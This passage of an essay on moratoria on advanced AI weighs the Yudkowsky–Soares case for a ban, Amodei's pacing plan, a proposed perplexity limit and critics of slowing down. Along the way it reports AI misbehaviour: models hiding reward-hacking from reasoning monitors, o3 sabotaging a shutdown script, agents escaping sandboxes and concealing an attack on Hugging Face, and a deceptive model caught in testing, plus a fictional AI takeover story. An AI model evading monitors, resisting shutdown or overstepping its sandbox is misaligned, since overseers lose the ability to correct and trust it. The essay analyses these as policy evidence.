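The superintelligence statement gives the public a say in when the prohibition ends. The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults and published it with the statement in October 2025. Hardin reports that 64 percent thought superintelligence should not be developed until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. Seventy-three percent wanted robust regulation, and only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The Center for AI Safety describes the main result as about two in three adults opposing superintelligence "at least until" it is proven safe and controllable. That wording would also cover people who never want it built.

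The sponsor was campaigning for the policy it asked about, so its questions deserve scrutiny. Few people would say that companies should build a dangerous machine before anyone knows it is safe, so a question that includes that condition is likely to attract agreement. The answers might change if the question mentioned medical advances that a prohibition could delay, or a foreign rival that might ignore it. Support for more ordinary oversight was about as high. The institute's newsletter that month reported that nearly 70 percent of US voters, and the same share of Republicans, called oversight of AI companies extremely or very important.

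Max Tegmark, the institute's president, overstated the poll's result when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have subtracted the 5 percent who supported unregulated development from 100. But the other 95 percent would include anyone with no opinion or happy with rapid development under stricter rules.

A government could not use even a neutral version of the poll to decide when to lift the prohibition. People who oppose superintelligence until it is safe have not said they would want it afterwards, and some might still object to losing their jobs or to handing so much power to its owners. A government would have to ask the public again once scientists agreed that the work was safe. It would also have to decide how large a majority counts as "strong public buy-in", and whether Americans alone could give it for everyone else.

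## The case for restraint: banning superintelligence or slowing the approach to it

Eliezer Yudkowsky chose not to sign the pause letter of March 2023 because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* magazine that month that governments should shut down all large training runs, indefinitely and worldwide. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, set out the full argument in a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any company or government builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also fears losing control of AI, but he wants to continue building it at a slower pace.

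### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction

The book begins with how engineers make a model. They understand the algorithm that adjusts the weights, but not what the resulting billions of numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that AI is grown rather than crafted, and they compare the weights to DNA. A biologist can read every letter of a person's genome and still be unable to say how that person will behave. When a model threatens a user or cheats on a test, there is no faulty line of code for engineers to find and delete.

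Researchers have started to look inside the models, though. In 2025 a team at Anthropic found that Claude had picked the word "rabbit" to end the second line of a rhyming couplet before it began writing that line. When the team suppressed that concept, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. Better tools of this kind might let developers find and remove a dangerous aim without understanding every weight. Yudkowsky and Soares welcome the research but think it lags far behind the models. They add that detecting a bad thought is different from knowing how to build a mind that won't have it, and that training a model until the detector stops flagging it may only teach it to evade the detector. OpenAI saw something like this in 2025 when its researchers penalized a model for planning to cheat in its written reasoning. The model mostly kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Few people in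 the field dispute that developers understand little of what they have made, and Amodei said much the same in an essay that year.

This ignorance would matter less if training reliably produced the goals developers want. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it does, mainly because of human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and it gave them a taste for sugar because sugary food kept them alive. Their descendants invented contraception and sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution rewarded would not have predicted either invention. Similarly, a model rewarded for helpful answers acquires whatever drives produced those answers in training. Those drives may produce very different behavior once the model has more options.

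The philosopher William MacAskill objected, in a review of the book, that developers have much finer control than evolution had. They can watch a model in a huge variety of situations, including ones designed to tempt it, and reshape it throughout training. Dog breeding may be a closer comparison than evolution, and it produced animals that are friendly to people. Models also learn from human writing, so they start with a detailed picture of what people value. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model can have this picture without caring about it. They also point out that developers can only watch a model while it lacks the power to do as it likes, and that the human sweet tooth led people to useful foods until they could manufacture sweeteners.

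The comparison with evolution is a good reason to think a model's goals will likely differ somewhat from the intended ones, and models that cheat are evidence that this already happens. The comparison is much weaker support for the claim that the goals will differ so much that a machine pursuing them would leave no room for people.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence that wanted something incompatible with human survival would defeat us, and that we can know this without knowing how, just as someone playing chess against the best program can predict the result but not the program's moves. In their book's story, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer, earns and steals money, and spreads an engineered virus, after which a weakened humanity hands more and more work to machines. They offer the story only as an illustration, since a real superintelligence would presumably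 find a better plan than two human writers could.

But chess has fixed rules and no hidden pieces, while plans in the world can fail for lack of materials, time or luck. Even a brilliant machine would need to run experiments and obtain factories, and people with their own AI systems would be working against it. The book's answer is that a machine can pay or persuade people to do physical work until it no longer needs them. Other AI systems would protect humanity only if somebody had aligned them. These obstacles are a good reason to think that a machine slightly more intelligent than people could fail, and that its failure could serve as a warning. They are less reassuring about a machine that greatly outperforms everyone at strategy, persuasion and engineering.

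A machine that defeated humanity might still let people live. With the resources of the whole solar system, it would give up very little by sparing the Earth, so even a very slight concern for people would be enough. Yudkowsky answered this objection in a 2024 essay by comparing the machine to the businessman Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he put at $170 billion. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is about $77, and a stranger who asks him for $77 is unlikely to get it. The comparison works for a machine that cares nothing for people. But most rich people would pay far more than $77 to avoid killing someone, so it does not show what a machine with a faint concern for people would do.

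Engineers normally make a technology safe by learning from early failures, which works only if people survive those failures. Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe. Its builders can test it on the ground for years, but it has to work in space, where nobody can reach it. Space agencies have lost probes to mistakes that a technician on the spot could have fixed. Similarly, an AI might behave well while it is too weak to resist correction. The first real test would come with the first model strong enough to resist, and if that model behaved badly, people would not be able to correct it and try again.

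Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, had criticized this reasoning in 2022. He said Yudkowsky treated the need to get alignment right on the first critical try as if it meant that developers could learn nothing from earlier failures. A model just short of dangerous should show many of the same faults on a smaller scale, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that researchers can learn something from weaker models, but they expect the decisive change to come when a model can tell that it would win.

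How much this matters depends on how much stronger each model is than the last. If the steps are small, developers test their methods a little further each time. If AI systems take over AI research and make several steps of progress within weeks, developers may pass the critical point before they have studied the earlier failures. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that it relies on such a sudden leap without properly arguing for one.

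All four premises must be true for the conclusion to follow. Someone who gives each an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should put the chance of extinction from building superintelligence at about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That is far below the near certainty Yudkowsky and Soares express, but nobody would let a company test an aircraft with a 41 percent, or even a 4 percent, chance of killing everyone on Earth. The case for a ban therefore holds even with considerable doubt about the premises, as long as the ban would lower the risk.

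Yudkowsky and Soares want the ban to cover much more than superintelligence, because nobody knows in advance which training run would produce it. They want governments to put all the most advanced chips under international monitoring, and suggest that this apply to anyone with more than eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also outlaw published research into more efficient AI methods. Draft treaties have since worked out such rules in detail. Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer a safety test that would lift the ban within a few years. One of their hopes is that people will learn to increase human intelligence, and that the more intelligent people will solve alignment.

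### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought a proposed ban to the US Congress in September 2026. Their bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had established safety rules, and direct the United States to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence from being developed anywhere. MeriTalk reports that the regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency.

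The bill combines a ban on superintelligence with a temporary moratorium, and the ban would be weak on its own. If Congress banned only superintelligence, companies could keep training stronger models until one was superintelligent, and they might find out only afterwards.

The main complaint about the bill is that it sets the threshold for superintelligence in the wrong place. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines a system as superintelligent if it can match or outperform people at a wide variety of mental tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected in November that such a ban would criminalize today's AI.

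*Reason* has a good case, going by the wording of the summary. Hinton, Russell and the other signatories of the 2025 statement were worried about AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Under the bill, a system only has to match humans across a broad range of tasks. Current models translate, write software and answer legal and medical questions at least as well as many people do. A court could reasonably find that they qualify, especially since the definition does not specify whether "human" means an average adult or the best expert in each field.

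Sanders and Casar's alternative test is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. It covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. This test describes the danger better but is much harder to apply, because nobody can safely ask a model to demonstrate that ability. According to Common Dreams, the bill would also prohibit programs capable of subverting shutdown commands. That might cover existing models too, since the research group Palisade found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to switch it off.

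A supporter could answer that the threshold is deliberately low, because a law that takes effect only when superintelligence exists would be too late. That is a good argument for a safety margin, and the eight-chip limit in Yudkowsky and Soares's plan rests on the same reasoning. But voters who support a ban on superintelligence have not necessarily agreed to give up the chatbots they already use. The bill would be clearer if it applied the permanent ban only to systems far beyond human ability and left today's models to the temporary pause and the regulator.

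Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the bill's full text was not yet public when Sanders announced it on September 3, so how much support it would receive was unclear. By November, Casar was calling a narrower measure a priority for the next Congress. It would ban recursive self-improvement, which Amodei also wants the law to restrict.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

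In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes two developments that had changed his mind about the speed of AI by September 2026. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He believed that a swarm of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could do catastrophic damage, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

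Amodei's alarm had grown quickly. In a policy essay that June, he had treated cyberattacks as the danger already present. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind".

By pacing he means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have done so. Training would continue. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

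1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
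3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to bringing in embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. The company already publishes model documentation and risk reports that run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Brittney Ball (2026) highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Evaluators working on site can look for what a report leaves out. Without them, rivals would have no good way to tell whether a company had kept a promise to slow down.

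Competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Cooperation with China is even harder. Amodei wants it alongside continued export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. These aims conflict to some extent, because the United States would be asking China for trust while trying to keep it behind. Amodei would answer that a lead gives democracies time to be careful.

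In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. Amodei still considered a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believed that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe developers could not build AI safely.

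This reasoning depends mostly on Amodei's belief that safe development is possible. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and he rejects the comparison to a roll of the dice with fixed odds. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree that care matters and still say that nobody yet knows how to be careful enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts a good outcome more than he argues for it. Amodei is surely right that choices affect the risk, but this does not show that any choice now available would make it small.

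### A limit on how well models predict text

Limiting the speed of AI progress requires a way to measure that progress. On November 22, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as a measure that all developers could share. Before post-training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain those predictions are.

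Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 just before each appears. The probability it gives the whole sequence is their product, 1/64. A model that divided its probability equally among four tokens at each step would also give the sequence 1/64, so the perplexity is 4. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of the perplexity, called the loss, which here is about 1.39. A lower loss means better prediction.

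To predict the last page of a detective story, a language model needs to work out who did it, as well as write grammatically. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of this kind, and he expects more transformative ones as models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Measured in natural logarithms, that loss corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 2, or the uncertainty of a coin toss at each token. He does not know what the new abilities will be, and he expects today's main ways of checking alignment to become less reliable as models approach that loss.

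He therefore proposed "common limits", which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone. His example was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Like Russell's rule, the proposal would be a moratorium on everything above the limits, which goes further than the word "pacing" suggests.

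Eight days later Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to build it. They want laboratories to agree on how much smarter than people AI may become, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. But in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it imperative to continue building smarter AI.

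Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is too harsh on the principle, because a limit that can rise later still binds until somebody meets the condition for raising it, but it is a fair description of the proposal so far, which does not yet forbid any particular model.

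Companies are also hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. The second then seems much closer to a limit although it is no better. Developers could avoid this by measuring loss per character on the same passage, but they would have to agree on the passage and keep it out of everyone's training data.

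On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's proposal and published his own company's pretraining losses in return, but he also raised deeper problems in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what makes a model capable. The table shows the OpenAI models he used as examples, with capability scores that combine many tests. The figures come from *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on his post, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

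| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. And if a rule restricted only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns its rewards, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, companies could also spend the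 waiting time finding better ways to train.

Kaplan would add three measures: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but developers can take them only after most of the work is done. Loss, by contrast, falls fairly predictably as compute increases, as Kaplan helped to show in 2020, so a developer can estimate it before starting a run. A sensible rule might use loss to decide whether a run may begin and the other measures to decide what happens to the model afterwards. Pachocki, who asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", could probably accept that. Neither of them could rely on a number that companies can manipulate freely, so any such limit would need inspectors like the ones Amodei proposes.

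### What divides a ban from a slowdown

Altman would rather give up superintelligence than control, and Amodei would stop if he thought safety was impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares think it already is. The two camps differ mainly over what researchers can learn from models weaker than a superintelligence. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong, and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that researchers cannot learn from a model too weak to take over what it would do if it could.

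They disagree in much the same way about handing alignment research to AI. The book argues that any AI capable of solving the problem would be too dangerous to trust. That is too simple, since people can often check work they could not have done themselves, and a weaker AI could help with many smaller problems. But someone would still have to judge whether the combined results were enough to make a superintelligence safe.

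The evidence so far does not settle the matter. Amodei's view would look much stronger if a developer could predict how its next model would misbehave and fix it with methods developed on the last one. OpenAI fell short of that with the deceptive successor to GPT-6 Astra, although its tests caught the problem before release, as Amodei would hope. But Pachocki, who supports pacing, expects such checks to become less reliable as models improve. That is a problem for anyone who wants to keep building more capable models, because if checks weaken faster than researchers can replace them, a slower approach only postpones the danger.

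The two camps also differ over whether the companies can be trusted to set the pace. Sanders says it is irresponsible for society to let them build even more advanced products when their leaders admit they do not fully understand the technology. Amodei would not rely on trust alone, and wants evaluators inside the companies and a law that binds all of them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

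METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early outside assessment, shows how much this can achieve. METR spent part of the autumn studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, and METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions. Still, readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing the best evidence for them, and METR reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

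Distrust of the companies is a reason for outside control, but not necessarily for a ban. A government that distrusted Anthropic could set and enforce Amodei's speed limits itself. Someone convinced that nobody can align a superintelligence would want a ban even if they trusted Anthropic completely. Amodei gives the embedded evaluators the job of checking, reporting and assessing, but not the power to halt a training run. Until a law gives someone else that power, Anthropic will decide for itself whether it is time to stop.

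## The case against moratoria: doubtful danger, distraction and power

Some critics who reject Amodei's plan would accept a slowdown if someone other than the AI companies ran it. Others see no danger that would justify slowing down. A reply to one group's objection often doesn't address the other's.

### Whether the danger is real

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when the pause letter appeared, opposed it at once. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". He expected machines to surpass people one day, but he thought it too early to ask how to make such a machine safe because nobody had a design for one. He compared the question to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. Engineers eventually made turbojets extremely reliable. He also believed that the desire to dominate comes from human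 evolution and that intelligence alone does not produce it.

LeCun also had a low opinion of language models, and some of his claims about them were specific enough to test. In a January 2022 podcast, he said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

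In 2023 he argued mathematically that these models would fail at long tasks. A model writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a 1-in-1,000 chance of taking the answer off course for good. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. The arithmetic is right but assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. A model that runs its own code can detect a failed test and go back to fix the error. If it repairs 99 of every 100 mistakes, its chance of getting through 10,000 tokens rises to about 90 percent. METR has since found a Claude model that could work for at least 16 hours, which clearly contradicts his claim.

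In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI only reproduces what people already know, though he now makes exceptions for mathematics and software, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. These exceptions are large, because software is the skill that an AI system most needs to break into computers or to help build its successor. The fear of recursive self-improvement therefore does not depend on any other field.

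LeCun's remaining criticism, reported in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026), is that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. His new company, AMI Labs, is developing "world models" to overcome this. They learn to predict a simplified description of what will happen next, such as a cup falling off a table, without predicting every detail. The criticism matters a great deal for robots but much less for an agent that attacks computer networks. It also offers little reassurance in the long run, because if AMI Labs succeeds, AI will have the ability that LeCun considers missing.

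The attack on Hugging Face does not worry LeCun either. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, and he blamed OpenAI's leaky and badly designed sandboxes. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible. LeCun is right that better engineering could have contained the agents, but his account does not explain why they hid what they were doing. If a leading company cannot build a secure sandbox, that is a reason to make it stop until it can build one.

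In Seoul, LeCun said that developing AI would be safer than building jets, given proper safety standards. Russell uses the same comparison to argue that AI developers must meet such standards first, as aircraft makers must before a plane flies. LeCun also expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, so that no system suddenly becomes powerful enough to rule over people. If he is right, developers will have time to learn from small failures. That is a good argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against pacing, which is meant to keep progress gradual.

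The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who helped write the first popular web browser, went further than LeCun in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He argued that AI is mathematics and code, has no motives because it is not alive, and will no more come to life than a toaster will. But Russell's coffee robot does not have to be alive to disable its off switch, and the model that escaped its sandbox in the summer of 2026 did so without being alive.

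Andreessen also complained that people who predicted catastrophe offered no testable hypothesis. This was a fair challenge in 2023, and researchers have since tested parts of the argument. Palisade's finding that o3 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script supports the claim that models may resist control, though it does not show that such behavior would lead to extinction. Andreessen opposes strict rules, and in August 2025 his firm helped fund and launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend on elections. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who now wants limits on how far AI may exceed people, also backed the group.

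Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, told a San Francisco conference in September 2026 to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He has an obvious interest in fast AI development, but his argument is serious. In January he said that talk of the end of the world scares people away from the investments that would make AI safer. Engineers often make a product safer by improving it, and a more capable model makes fewer careless mistakes. But greater capability can make deliberate misbehavior harder to catch, which is why Pachocki expects today's checks to become less reliable. 유 (2026) reports in *AI 멸망설 10%? 극히 희박"…팔로알토·엔비디아 CEO, ‘AI 속도 조절론’에 일침* that Huang and the head of the security company Palo Alto Networks dismissed talk of extinction and pacing as unrealistic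 scaremongering. Huang has also attacked Hinton's record as a forecaster.

David Sacks, an investor who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, relies less on denying the danger. He argues that a company worried about its own models can slow down by itself. In a post quoted in Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), he told Amodei to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Companies already face huge product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack. Customers also dislike unpredictable models, so giving up some power for reliability after the Hugging Face attack was good business. On this view, an agreement among rivals to slow down would only create a cartel.

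OpenAI's pause shows that Sacks is partly right. But liability cannot make a company pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected cost is $500 billion to the world but only $10 billion to the company's shareholders, so they have far too little reason to prevent the damage. A company that slows down alone may also lose customers to a less careful rival. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta nevertheless opposes a coordinated slowdown too.

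### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept that AI may become as important as electricity. Their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that it will also take decades to change the world, about as long as electricity did.

Their reason is that after a method is invented, companies still have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to rearrange their work around them. Factory owners could buy electric motors for decades before productivity rose much, because a factory built around a central steam engine needed a new layout to benefit. Better AI speeds up some of these stages more than others. Suppose a hospital tool takes one year to develop and another nine to test, approve, buy and fit into ward routines. If AI makes development ten times faster, patients get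 the tool after 9.1 years instead of 10.

The delays tend to be longest where mistakes are most dangerous, because hospitals and their regulators demand evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that a badly misaligned machine would ever get the power to cause a catastrophe. They argue that a system that misread its instructions that badly would already have failed at many smaller jobs, so nobody would have given it a bigger one.

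Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting models is a poor way to prevent misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Email filters and secure operating systems work whether a person or any model wrote the message. They call this approach resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harms it cannot foresee. They fear that keeping AI in a few hands would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on the same few systems and fewer people could study their faults or build defenses.

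Some of the evidence from 2026 fits this view. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, even though few workplaces could be better prepared to use them. The October letter from computer scientists proposed disconnecting dangerous models from outside networks, a familiar security measure that works even if alignment is unsolved.

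The picture fits AI companies much less well. By Anthropic's own index, the share of its research that Claude led grew from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months. A hospital might have needed a decade for such a change, but Anthropic was both developer and customer and needed nobody's approval. Attackers do not have to wait for slow institutions either, since an agent that finds a flaw in a company's network can use it the same day.

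Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the results of faster AI research would still reach hospitals and factories slowly. That is probably true, and it is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden mass unemployment. But people who fear loss of control worry mainly about what happens inside laboratories and on the internet, where the delays are shortest.

Resilience works best against frequent, survivable harms, such as fraud and network break-ins. It cannot help after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to recover. Building resilience also takes time, which pacing could provide. If a software company needs three months to repair the flaws that a new model can find, delaying wider access to the model by three months leaves attackers with fewer flaws to exploit. The delay helps only if defenders have access to the model in the meantime, so Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about concentrating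 AI in a few hands still matters.

### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Two days after the pause letter became public, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose "Stochastic Parrots" paper the letter cited, published a statement against it. They wrote that distracting people with "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" was dangerous when AI was already doing harm. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build their systems, filling the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands.

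The four researchers wanted laws to make companies document and disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products. They did not defend rapid development, and they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media. They saw the race toward larger models as a set of choices driven by profit, so they thought people should ask who was choosing its direction as well as how fast it should go.

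Their claim about distraction implies that public concern is limited, so people who hear more about extinction should worry less about discrimination or misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in "Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms", published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society or emphasized its benefits. They then said how worried they were about different risks.

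The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more. This is good evidence against a simple version of the objection, in which worrying about catastrophe makes a person worry less about immediate harms.

The experiments do not show whether the same is true of institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but a newspaper has one front page and a parliamentary committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people felt soon after reading a few headlines, whereas Gebru and her colleagues also worried about what journalists and legislators would do over years. At least one legislature has dealt with both kinds of risk. The European Union completed its AI Act after months of headlines about extinction, and the act regulates hiring software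 as well as the most powerful general-purpose models.

Struckman and Kupiec found that many signatories of the pause letter shared its critics' priorities. The distraction objection therefore applies mainly to how campaigners justify a moratorium. A halt to larger training runs would not prevent governments from enforcing labor or privacy law, and it might give regulators time to catch up.

By 2026 the technology industry had adopted a version of the objection. One complaint in 유's report is that Terminator-style slogans hide real dangers such as swarms of agents. But Amodei had based his call for a slowdown largely on the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. Critics had once treated this danger as part of the fantasy, but it was now the practical problem that talk of extinction was supposedly distracting people from.

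### Whether leading companies would write the rules for themselves

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the officials who are supposed to regulate them. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines. In 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier, an airline that flew the major routes. This protected the established airlines from new competition on those routes, at their passengers' expense.

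Sacks accuses Amodei of a similar plan, which Fortune (2026) describes as using fear of AI to persuade the government to pass rules that suit Anthropic. Fortune answers Sacks's jibe about a "DMV for AI" (the American office that issues driving licenses) by noting that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because the companies do not need to seize the rules if they created them.

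The economist Alex Tabarrok replied in September that the standard account of regulatory capture does not fit, and his fellow blogger Tyler Cowen agreed in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026). The airlines wanted rules that kept competitors out while they continued to fly, but a pause on frontier training would stop the leading AI companies themselves. Smaller companies and developers of open-weight models could keep working until they caught up, which would give customers more choice. An established company that only wanted protection should prefer expensive licenses for newcomers to a limit on its own best product.

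This reply is strong, but a pause can still raise the leaders' profits. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year from their current models and spend $8 billion of it training the next ones, which leaves each with $2 billion. Neither can stop training alone without losing customers, but if the government stops both, each keeps the full $10 billion. Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, makes a similar argument that the biggest AI companies lose more money with every generation of their products, and that a moratorium would rescue them by eliminating competition. Dayen (2026), in *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?*, also says that slowing down is in the financial interest of Anthropic and OpenAI.

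The advantage would probably not last. In the example, a third company could spend a year catching up with the frozen models and then offer the same service for less. So the leaders could profit from a short pause but would need additional rules against newcomers to profit from a long one. A license for training or an order to stay below the frontier might keep newcomers out. An audit probably would not, because any developer able to train a frontier model already spends hundreds of millions of dollars and would rarely be deterred by the cost of an audit.

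A financial interest also does not show that the warnings are false. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, when Amodei had no job in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017 Amodei hired a policy adviser at OpenAI who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Many independent academics with no company to protect share his fears. Even LeCun, who calls Amodei "deluded", thinks that warning people about extinction is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which counts against the theory that the warnings are advertising. O'Callahan (2026), who signed the July letter, makes the same point about it in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* and vouches for the sincerity of the other signatories he knows.

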